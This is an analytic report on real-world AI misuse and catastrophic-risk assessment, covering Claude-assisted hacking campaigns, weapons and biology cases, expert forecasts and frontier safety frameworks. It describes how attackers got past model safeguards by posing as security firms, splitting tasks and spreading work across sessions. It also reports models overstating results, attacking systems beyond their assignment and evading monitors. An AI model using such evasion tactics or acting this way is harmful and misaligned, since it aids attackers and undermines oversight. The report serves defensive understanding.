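In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using Claude Code to attack technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A person chose each target. Copies of Claude then explored the target's network, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data they found. The attackers got Claude to take part by pretending to work for cybersecurity firms and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing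 its work and approving the next step.

The figure of 80 to 90 per cent leaves out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the software that gave Claude its tasks, and that this was the hardest part. They also had to check Claude's results, because it claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. Klein estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI. AI therefore seems to have made experts much faster, but a novice would probably have struggled to build the system or notice Claude's errors.

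Several outsiders doubted that the AI had added so much, and Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported on the dispute. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that Anthropic had published no technical traces for defenders to look for. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared those traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited the company for disclosing the attacks, but said nobody could tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done as well.

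Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker could watch them, when they had private models of their own. She suggested that they wanted to be noticed. If so, the campaign is a poor guide to how such groups normally use AI.

### The theft of Mexican government records

The Mexican case has better evidence because Gambit Security recovered files from the attacker's own servers. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), one person broke into nine government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Claude Code helped him get in and move through the networks, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analysed what he stole. He used that analysis to write new instructions for Claude. Each prompt led to about five commands on average.

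Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes an attacker who wrote in Spanish and told Claude to act as an elite hacker. An Anthropic representative told Claims Journal that Claude first warned him about his apparent intentions, then complied, but still refused some requests after the attacks had begun. The refusals made him work somewhat harder but didn't stop him.

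Gambit's list of stolen data, which Live Science quotes, includes 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the larger figure probably includes companies, duplicates or people who have died. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. In *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), the OECD, which keeps a public record of AI incidents, considered the denials but still classed the theft as a harm that had occurred.

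One of the victims was Monterrey's water and drainage utility. *AI in the Breach*, a report by Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems, analyses more than 350 files from the attack, most of them programs written by AI. After getting into the utility's office network, the attacker asked Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that linked the office computers to the industrial equipment. Although nobody had told it anything about industrial systems, Claude identified the server as important and tried to guess the password. The guesses failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the controls.

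Dragos saw no evidence that the attacker knew much about industrial equipment, so the AI supplied expertise that he apparently lacked. It also cut the work of writing attack tools from days or weeks to hours, but the techniques were all public already, and an ordinary login kept him out. His background is unknown, but he managed his own servers and used two AI models together, so he was probably not a beginner with computers.

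In another case, Anthropic says that criminals who broke into an energy company claimed they could change the current delivered by electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic doesn't say whether the claim was true.

### Students, an activist and ready-made tools

The attackers in GTG-10007 were more experienced than CyberScoop suggests when it calls their search for software flaws an "exploit foundry run by Chinese undergraduates". Two of them were studying computing, and one of the two had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. In their system, a lead agent divided work among many others, and 13 more agents collected military and government material on a schedule.

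The group confirmed several new flaws in a major security product in its own laboratory. Another workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment in one month. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these were real, but The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* leaves out the word "possible". Anthropic also doesn't estimate how much of the whole operation AI carried out. It describes only three organisations, out of roughly 50 targets, that the group broke into or stole data from. As with GTG-1002, AI mainly let trained people do more.

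Anthropic goes further, concluding from its September cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its best example is a French-speaking activist who worked alone against 42 targets, including political parties, news organisations and think tanks. He broke into at least 14 and built a website where anyone could search by name for people connected with a political movement. This work would once have taken a team. But Anthropic doesn't establish what he could have done without AI, and he may already have been a good programmer.

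A study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they coordinated AI systems rather than for their technical skill. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that about two thirds of the accounts had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. Coordinating AI also takes skill, but people may learn it faster than hacking, and sellers can build it into tools for people who never learn it.

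Check Point Research describes EvilTokens as a commercial service that takes over email accounts, uses open-weight models to search the messages for payments, and drafts fraudulent requests in the victim's style. Buyers need no knowledge of AI, so this is a clearer case of a tool replacing skill than any of the large break-ins. Check Point Research doesn't say how many buyers were novices or how much money buyers stole.

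Cheap AI can also help a criminal reach more victims without becoming more skilled. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on its dating apps. In two weeks in April 2026, these personas exchanged about 2.4 million messages with at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep talking. The studio still hired real people for video calls because Claude couldn't make them.

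### Missile and drone developers

Anthropic's September report covers six cases connected with conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. People used Claude to develop weapons software in four of the cases, and to find suppliers or gather intelligence in the other two.

The Yemeni case came closest to producing a working weapon. A group in the north of the country was developing a guided rocket and two kinds of missile, and used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. One copy of Claude wrote guidance software, another did research and another checked the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests, but the group hid its purpose and spread the work across separate sessions. The group then test-fired a rocket. Within hours it asked Claude what had gone wrong, which suggests that the test failed.

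Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever had a usable weapon. The group already had hardware and relevant expertise, but AI may have replaced programmers it would otherwise have needed to find. That is valuable help for a small group under sanctions or at war. Banning the accounts couldn't undo all of that help, because the group had already built simulation tools that ran without Claude.

A small team of Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. They designed the software to choose targets, including people, and to detonate the drones without a person's approval. They loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards, but tested the swarm itself only in simulation. The freelancers had technical experience, and Anthropic found that they used most of their accounts for ordinary commercial work. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia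 shows why such software matters, though Anthropic doesn't connect the freelancers with that attack.

### Biological research with an unclear purpose

The biology cases are harder to classify as attacks. Anthropic describes five groups of working scientists whose research could help make either medicines or weapons, but says, "We do not assert that they intended harm". Most used hidden or resold access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

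The help they received varied widely. In one case, Anthropic's classifier blocked every exchange about a grant application for work on making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator of the platform involved returned within days and set the platform to send sensitive requests to other companies' models. Another researcher spent weeks planning work on bird flu. Safeguards on stronger models restricted this person to older, weaker ones, which helped mostly with data analysis and study design. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The application was partly about how to weaken such viruses, and the classifier did not block it.

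The remaining two researchers worked on venoms and toxins. Anthropic's classifier hardly interfered, because it was meant to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, while these two were specialists designing new molecules with possible medical uses.

In these cases, AI only saved experts time, and probably not much in the bird flu case. A grant application can be persuasive even if the proposed experiment wouldn't work. The cases also give almost no information about untrained people like those in the laboratory trials. Anthropic doesn't treat the cases as evidence that a biological attack with Claude's help is imminent. When it reviewed 30 days of use connected with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

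### Bombers who consulted chatbots

Criminal investigations can show what someone asked a chatbot before an attack. On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US special forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel just before the vehicle exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Las Vegas police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already on the internet and had warned him against illegal activity. A soldier with his training could presumably have found the same information without ChatGPT, so it seems to have made little difference.

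In May 2025, a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed Guy Bartkus, who set it off, and injured four other people. The FBI said in court papers that he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. That doesn't prove he would have failed without it. He also needed chemicals, and prosecutors accused another man, Daniel Park, of supplying them. The alleged plot against the White House event also depended on finding someone who could provide the weapons.

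Neither bombing was a mass-casualty attack, and Anthropic describes none in its September report, so these cases include no credible example of AI help leading to mass deaths. One could still exist, because police may not recover or publish a dead attacker's chats. Even if investigators found that a mass killer had consulted a chatbot, they would still have to show that its answers made a difference.

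### What reports of misuse leave out

Developers see only what people do with their own models. For example, Anthropic could see the requests that reached Claude from the platform that sent refused biology requests to other companies, but not those companies' answers. Stolen accounts make misuse even harder to see. The French-speaking activist used other customers' access keys for a month, so his activity was mixed in with theirs.

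Attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers are even harder to detect, and members of criminal forums recommend it for that reason. Check Point Research found that every operation in its digest was discovered through the attackers' carelessness or an AI company's monitoring, and none through the victims' defences. A careful attacker with a private model would probably have escaped notice or looked like a skilled person working by hand. Anthropic investigates its users and publishes what it finds, so Claude's prominence in these cases is weak evidence that attackers prefer it.

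Failed attempts rarely become recorded cases. Nobody outside the AI company hears about a novice who asks for help, gets a refusal and gives up, or who follows bad advice and achieves nothing. Without counting these people, nobody can calculate how often AI help leads to success. Ten novices breaking into companies would be alarming if 20 had tried, but much less so if 20,000 had. Anthropic also says it chose its September cases because they were notable and new, not typical, so they probably make misuse look more sophisticated than it usually is.

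Firms also have commercial reasons to publish some cases and not others. The Stack reported that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" about attacks to get open-source models regulated out of existence. A frightening report can also advertise a powerful model, and companies such as Gambit Security, Dragos and Check Point sell protection. But publishing has a downside for Anthropic too, because each case describes how its safeguards failed. Anthropic removes the institutions, countries and biological agents from its biology cases, so outsiders can't check its judgement. It says that, to its knowledge, no other company has published evidence of this kind, so almost all the public record consists of cases Anthropic selected.

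Victims may have reasons to deny an attack. Files from an attacker's server avoid some of these problems, because their contents don't depend on what the developer or the victim wants to disclose. But investigators can usually get these files only when the attacker has been careless, so this evidence also leaves out the attackers who are best at hiding.

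## Expert estimates of how likely these harms are

Researchers can't tell from recorded attacks how likely a catastrophe is, so they ask experts and forecasters for estimates. These range from a fraction of 1 per cent to more than 20 per cent, but the questions differ so much that many of the estimates could be right at once.

### An epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths

For its 2025 paper *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. It also asked how that risk would change if language models gained certain abilities, and how it would change under various safeguards.

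The median expert put the baseline risk of such an epidemic at 0.3 per cent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent a year if models had several further abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If these annual risks stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic over five years would be 1.5 per cent at the baseline and 7.3 per cent at the higher estimate. The expected number of deaths a year rises from at least 300 to at least 1,500. Safeguards would have to prevent four out of five of these epidemics to bring the risk back to the baseline.

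The 1.5 per cent estimate applies only once models have the abilities in question, and it doesn't cover when that will happen. Models may already be close on the troubleshooting test, since o3 outscored most individual virologists in 2025, though a top team is harder to match. But Active Site's laboratory trial found that a model's high score doesn't guarantee it will help novices with lab work.

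The Forecasting Research Institute reported in its follow-up that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing that trial's results. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the risk of an outbreak would only double. That makes sense if an attacker needs motive and materials as well as skill. Their estimates also moved closer together, but they had just read one another's forecasts, so the agreement doesn't necessarily make the estimates more accurate. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, predicted the trial's outcome better than specialists in biosecurity or virology did. One trial is a limited test of forecasting skill, but it is a reason for some caution about the median expert's figures.

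### Weapons, cyberattacks and extinction

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a much broader question, surveying 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts gave probabilities only for risks within their own expertise. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses within five years.

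The experts' average estimate was a 21 per cent chance of a catastrophe from people using AI for weapons or cyberattacks, if organisations and governments carried on as before. The 95 per cent interval ran from about 15 to 28 per cent. These figures are means, which a few very high answers can raise, whereas the epidemic study reported medians. Adding up the estimates for the 24 risks would not give a total risk, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities".

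Other estimates concern extinction or something close to it. The Week's *AI* reports a 2022 survey of AI experts, and Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament. Individuals have also given their own figures. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with humanity's future. His colleague Evan Hubinger, whose job is to keep AI systems in line with human values, publicly agreed with him and gave an estimate, according to Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* reports Amodei's 2025 figure for the chance that things go "really, really badly", a phrase that could mean almost anything.

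| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts in the epidemic study** | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | One year, 2028 | Median 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gains the stated abilities |
| **Saeri and colleagues' panel** | Catastrophe from AI used for weapons or cyberattacks | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Mean 21%, or 12% with practical safeguards |
| **Saeri and colleagues' panel** | Catastrophe from misaligned AI | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Mean about 17%, or 9% with practical safeguards |
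| **Forecasting tournament** | Human extinction caused by AI | This century | Roughly 3% |
| **AI experts surveyed in 2022** | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Not given | Median 10% |
| **Hubinger** | Human extinction caused by AI | Next ten years | Over 10% |
| **Amodei** | Things go very badly | Not given | 25% |

None of these figures separates harm done through machines from other harm, so readers can't use the table to work out the chance of, for example, a mass robot hijacking. Saeri and colleagues' weapons category combines autonomous weapons with malware and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The extinction estimates cover extinction by any means, and according to the Hindustan Times, people who worry about extinction don't usually picture robots hunting people down.

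*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) expresses likelihoods in words instead of numbers, following a scale from UK government intelligence assessments. It finds a "realistic possibility" (roughly 40 to 50 per cent on that scale) that AI-enabled coordination will increase the threat from non-state groups on all three of its measures. This is the chance that AI makes the threat worse, not the chance of an attack. The paper also treats catastrophic biological terrorism as especially uncertain.

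Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares the two threats but gives no numerical estimate. He told AFP that human misuse is the greater risk for the next year or two, and that fears of extinction don't apply to current AI systems (*Doomsday tech*, carried by Prothom Alo).

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Much of the difference comes from how people define a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues would count an attack about seven times as costly as the self-spreading programs of 2017, even if nobody died. Forecasting tournaments have used much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, and produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. The Delphi panel's estimate of 21 per cent is 60 times the highest of these. Saeri and colleagues attribute the gap to the definitions, though the tournaments also had different participants.

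The period an estimate covers also matters, and it is easy to misreport. Hubinger was talking about the next ten years, but a summary above the Los Angeles Times article applied his figure to "this decade", which has only about four years left. If the risk is spread evenly, 10 per cent over ten years is about 4 per cent over four.

Experts may also imagine different conditions. Saeri and colleagues described the safeguards in their second scenario only as practical and cost-effective, because they feared that more detail would influence the answers. One expert might have pictured compulsory licences for AI developers, while another pictured a few voluntary audits. The fall from 21 to 12 per cent therefore reflects both how well experts think safeguards work and which ones they guess governments and companies would adopt.

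The lack of past cases affects some forecasts more than others. Researchers estimating the risk of cyberattacks can use databases of software flaws, reports of break-ins and tests against real targets. Those estimating the risk of deliberate biological attacks have few past cases to use, and those cases differ greatly from one another. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that nobody can check a model of biological risk against outcomes that haven't happened, so the model's figures are organised expert opinion rather than measurements. Even for cyberattacks, the good data describe ordinary break-ins and are much less useful for estimating the risk of an attack that causes a million deaths.

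Experts' record of predicting AI progress is another reason to doubt their estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares two surveys about high-level machine intelligence, roughly meaning AI that can do every task better than people. The median expert gave it an even chance of arriving by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the survey a year later. This 13-year shift suggests that the earlier group had underestimated how fast AI was improving. In the laboratory trial, however, forecasters overestimated how well the novices would do. A forecast of AI-assisted attacks depends on judging both AI progress and what novices can do, so the two errors may partly cancel out, but forecasters can't rely on that.

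The same paper warns that surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about AI's potential, and that the wording of a question can substantially change the answers. Medians also do not show how much experts disagree. In one 2025 survey, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81 per cent, and another quarter put it at only 30 per cent.

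### Putting a price on imagined disasters

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to estimate the cost of disasters that have never happened. They take the idea from a US terrorism insurance programme, which sends insurers a precise description of an imaginary attack and asks how much they would lose. The insurers don't have to predict whether anyone will attempt it. Carpenter and colleagues would add that question and repeat the exercise for many AI disasters:

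1. A team writes a detailed scenario, including who acts, what happens at each step and where a different decision would have prevented the disaster.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for disasters that have really happened.
4. The organisers combine the estimates and publish them with the scenario.
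5. The team writes another scenario and the process starts again.

In the simplest version, disasters happen at random but at a steady average rate. The expected yearly loss from each kind of disaster is its yearly frequency multiplied by its average loss, and the total is the sum over all kinds. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a government wants to know the risk from hijacked delivery and warehouse robots.

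| Event | Frequency | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small hijackings, which have happened before** | Once in 2 years | $40 million | $20 million |
| **Imagined: a false update disables one maker's robots** | Once in 50 years | $3 billion | $60 million |
| **Imagined: a shared flaw halts most ports for months** | Once in 1,000 years | $200 billion | $200 million |
| **Total** | | | **$280 million** |

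An analyst who relied only on past hijackings would count just $20 million of the $280 million average annual loss, or about 7 per cent. If better checks on software updates halved the frequency of both imagined events, the checks would save an average of $130 million a year, which would give the government a rough idea of their value.

The rarest event contributes most of the total, and its frequency is the hardest to estimate. If the underwriters lowered their estimate from once in 1,000 years to once in 10,000, the event's expected loss would fall to $20 million and the total to $100 million. No one could observe losses for long enough to learn which estimate was right. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that imagined losses cannot be checked against reality.

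They want one group to write the scenarios and another to price them, because someone who has just written a frightening story may find it too believable. Sceptical underwriters can assign it a very low frequency. If the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, though, the exercise could raise a false alarm and lead a regulator to delay or ban useful AI. Carpenter and colleagues say a horrific scenario is not enough to justify the strictest rules.

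Their model also assumes that disasters occur independently, although one successful hack might inspire several more, and a power failure could spread to transport and banking. Attackers could learn from published scenarios, and a misaligned AI might choose a method that wasn't among them. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, but this would make it harder for outsiders to improve them. The total also leaves out every disaster that nobody has imagined, however many scenarios the writers produce.

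### Whether the numbers mean anything

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that percentages for AI doom are "absolutely unscientific", but he still wants governments to regulate AI. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) and says they help AI companies recruit. Prothom Alo also mentions sceptics who think scary warnings attract investors, at a time when Anthropic and OpenAI both expect to sell shares to the public.

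Hubinger's estimate came without a calculation that anyone could check, though a company's interest in a high number doesn't make the number wrong. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) made a similar criticism of academic studies of AI and biological risk, finding that they were at an early stage and often speculative or limited in their methods. Trials with people have since addressed some of this criticism, but they measure skill, so forecasters still have to guess how skill leads to attacks.

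Critics can also reasonably ask how an AI would do the damage. Coxon admitted on X that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Russell answers that chimpanzees probably couldn't list all the ways people might wipe them out, and that people would be in the same position with a superintelligent AI. This is a good reason not to treat the lack of a detailed mechanism as proof of safety, but it would support an estimate of 1 per cent just as well as one of 50 per cent. Detailed scenarios, such as those in RAND's extinction study, give critics particular steps to dispute, and underwriters can't price a disaster without them.

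Carpenter and colleagues answer the objection that no such catastrophe has ever happened. They say people tend to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst thing they remember, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. New abilities make the past an even poorer guide. If AI has raised the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent, there would still be an 86 per cent chance of ten years without one, compared with 97 per cent if AI had made no difference. A decade without such an epidemic would therefore be very weak evidence about which figure was right.

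Ten years without an epidemic would be much better evidence against a very high estimate than against one of 1 or 2 per cent a year. If the yearly risk were 20 per cent, the chance of this happening would be only 11 per cent. For risks of 1 or 2 per cent, forecasters will learn more, and sooner, from another laboratory trial than from waiting to see whether an epidemic happens.

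## How these threats enter catastrophic-risk assessments

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model long before forecasters agree on how likely a catastrophe is, so their safety policies rely mostly on capability thresholds. A company tests whether a model has reached a threshold and, if it has, assesses whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

### From a hazard to a decision

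Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the process in order, and other companies follow something similar:

1. Name the hazard, meaning an ability that could lead to severe harm, such as skill at breaking into computers.
2. Trace the path from that ability to the harm, and work out the least ability a model would need. This becomes the threshold.
3. Test whether the model has the ability.
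4. Estimate how much the safeguards reduce the risk.
5. Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its model could help someone cut off a town's water. The hazard is the model's hacking skill, and the path to harm runs through the utility's office computers to its pump controls. The company could test the model on a simulated network like UK AISI's. Its safeguards might include refusals and monitoring for suspicious accounts. The remaining risk is that someone gets past them and does serious damage, which depends partly on whether the utility can run its pumps by hand, and the company probably doesn't know whether it can.

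*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, the August 2025 paper that divides a scenario into hazard, event and consequence, concentrates on the event. It draws pathways for six risks. In the cyber pathway, someone uses a capable model in an attack that damages infrastructure or supply chains. The historical comparison is Stuxnet, a program that reportedly disabled 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. Drawing the pathway helps show who could interrupt it. For example, a developer could limit the model's abilities, and a plant owner could strengthen defences or prepare to limit the damage.

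Machines play a minor part in these pathways. Drones appear in one step of an AI takeover, and autonomous weapons appear only in a note about risks that resemble cyberattacks. The pathways have no probabilities, so a company can use them to help decide what to test, but not to judge which danger is most urgent.

Tests can underestimate a model's abilities, because the model may do better once users find cleverer ways to instruct it or connect it to better tools. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore treats any single test as a lower bound on ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 12 company policies covered accountability, but only 7 covered how to bring out a model's full abilities in testing.

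Google DeepMind acknowledges that the last step is largely a matter of judgement. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

### Where machines appear in the frameworks

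The table compares three companies' policies with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The Anthropic row refers to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. The international report surveys evidence for governments and sets no thresholds.

| Framework | Biological and chemical misuse | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Control of machines |
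|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | "High" for helping novices make known threats; "Critical" for novel threats or fully automated production | "High" for automating attacks on reasonably defended targets; "Critical" for well-defended ones | Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research; exploratory tiers for autonomy and deception | No threshold; included in the biological and cyber categories |
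| **Anthropic** | CB-1 for known weapons; CB-2 for novel ones | Tested separately from the weapons thresholds | Covers sabotage by a model and automated AI research | No threshold |
| **Google DeepMind** | Thresholds that also cover nuclear and radiological weapons | Threshold for help with attacks | Thresholds for AI research ability, and for stealth and awareness of its situation | No threshold |
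| **EU code** | One of four named risks | One of four named risks | One of four named risks; need not be permanent | Not a named risk |
| **International report** | A form of malicious use | A form of malicious use | A malfunction with no clear way to regain control | Not a separate risk |

None of the five sets a capability threshold for operating robots or industrial machinery. OpenAI comes closest, but it treats machines as a means to some other harm. A model would reach OpenAI's Critical biological threshold if it could use connected laboratory equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish without human involvement. OpenAI set its Critical cyber threshold partly because someone could hack military or industrial systems.

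OpenAI added a third route in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which it wrote to meet Californian law and the EU code. It published the framework in May and said that the older one remained the foundation. The new framework counts an AI's independent actions as loss of control if they would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft by a person. An agent that used a warehouse robot to attack someone would fit this description, although OpenAI's tiers for measuring loss of control concern autonomy and deception and don't mention robots.

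The two OpenAI documents also set very different thresholds for severe harm. The older one requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer one covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. If hijacked port machinery killed 200 people, the incident would count as severe under the newer document but might fall well short of the older one's threshold.

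Google DeepMind deems a model acceptable under its framework if the model reaches none of the listed thresholds. Because no threshold covers robot control, a model could be exceptionally good at controlling robots and still pass. The company says it keeps looking for new areas of risk and has other safety practices, so such a model might still face scrutiny.

Definitions of loss of control also differ. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that the EU code doesn't necessarily require the loss to be irreversible, while the international report's definition requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. If an AI briefly seized a fleet of delivery robots, the incident could therefore count as loss of control under the code but not under the report.

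### Known weapons and novel ones

In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 had reached its threshold for known chemical or biological weapons, CB-1, but not its threshold for novel ones, CB-2. It also reported in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These findings are compatible because a model could save a skilled team a lot of work without enabling it to make a new kind of weapon. But the two thresholds are hard to separate, since a team that saves enough time on familiar work can spend more time on something new.

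The distinction affects who the safeguards are for. Anthropic's classifier for known weapons hardly interfered with the two specialists working on toxins and venoms, so if a model is wrongly judged not to have reached CB-2, the more skilled users could face the weaker safeguards.

OpenAI reached a similar result for GPT-6 Astra, which it rated High but not Critical for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the scores behind the High rating. Astra often refused to answer, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counted refusals as correct answers:

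| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Virology troubleshooting** | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| **Errors in published laboratory procedures** | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| **Practical know-how, multiple choice** | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| **Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures** | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed two of the four thresholds on its actual answers and three with the adjustment. OpenAI describes the High rating as a precaution and says that laboratory trials with people could change it. This seems reasonable, because scores on written tests were poor predictors of novices' success in Active Site's trial. OpenAI also thinks that two of the tests may have become too easy to be useful.

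To decide whether Astra was Critical, OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, such as predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. These tests are relevant to designing something new, but none requires the model to operate laboratory equipment. Under OpenAI's definition, a model could also become Critical by making a *known* biological threat without a person's help, which might require little new design. A model with modest design skills and good control of an automated laboratory could therefore be more dangerous than these four scores suggest.

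### OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical cyber ability. It immediately tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical threshold.

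A model reaches the threshold if it can either find unknown flaws and build working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from a general instruction. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI gave that result limited weight because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used another that it recalled.

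OpenAI then built a test from more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate exercise, experts supervised Astra without giving it ideas. After 29 hours, it broke into a copy of a widely used browser that lacked some of the normal protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Starting with an ordinary user's access, it also gained full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

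The security company Irregular tested Astra independently. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI and Irregular may not mean the same thing by "hardened". Together, their results are good evidence that Astra is much better at hacking than its predecessor. Whether it could defeat "many" critical systems is still a matter of judgement, so calling it Critical was the cautious choice.

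The targets OpenAI describes include browsers, an operating system, mobile phones and cloud databases, but OpenAI doesn't report a successful attack on an industrial controller. The rating is therefore indirect evidence about power stations and waterworks. Their office networks use much of the same software, but their physical safeguards don't depend on it.

The 2025 framework also required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but didn't say what these would be. An early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had objected to this gap. In practice, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back its large training run until 28 August, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the stricter controls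 to both the Hugging Face attack and Astra.

OpenAI had to guard against both people misusing Astra and Astra itself taking unauthorised action. Against misuse, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added monitoring and limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set designed to get past its training, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Monitoring and access limits therefore have to stop many of the harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse.

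To prevent unauthorised action, OpenAI relied on better training and on monitors that read Astra's reasoning and can stop it. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra in none. In UK AISI's simulations, however, an early version of Astra did attack targets outside its assignment. The versions and tasks differed, but this is a good reason not to conclude from one test that Astra never attacks systems without authorisation. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when told to try.

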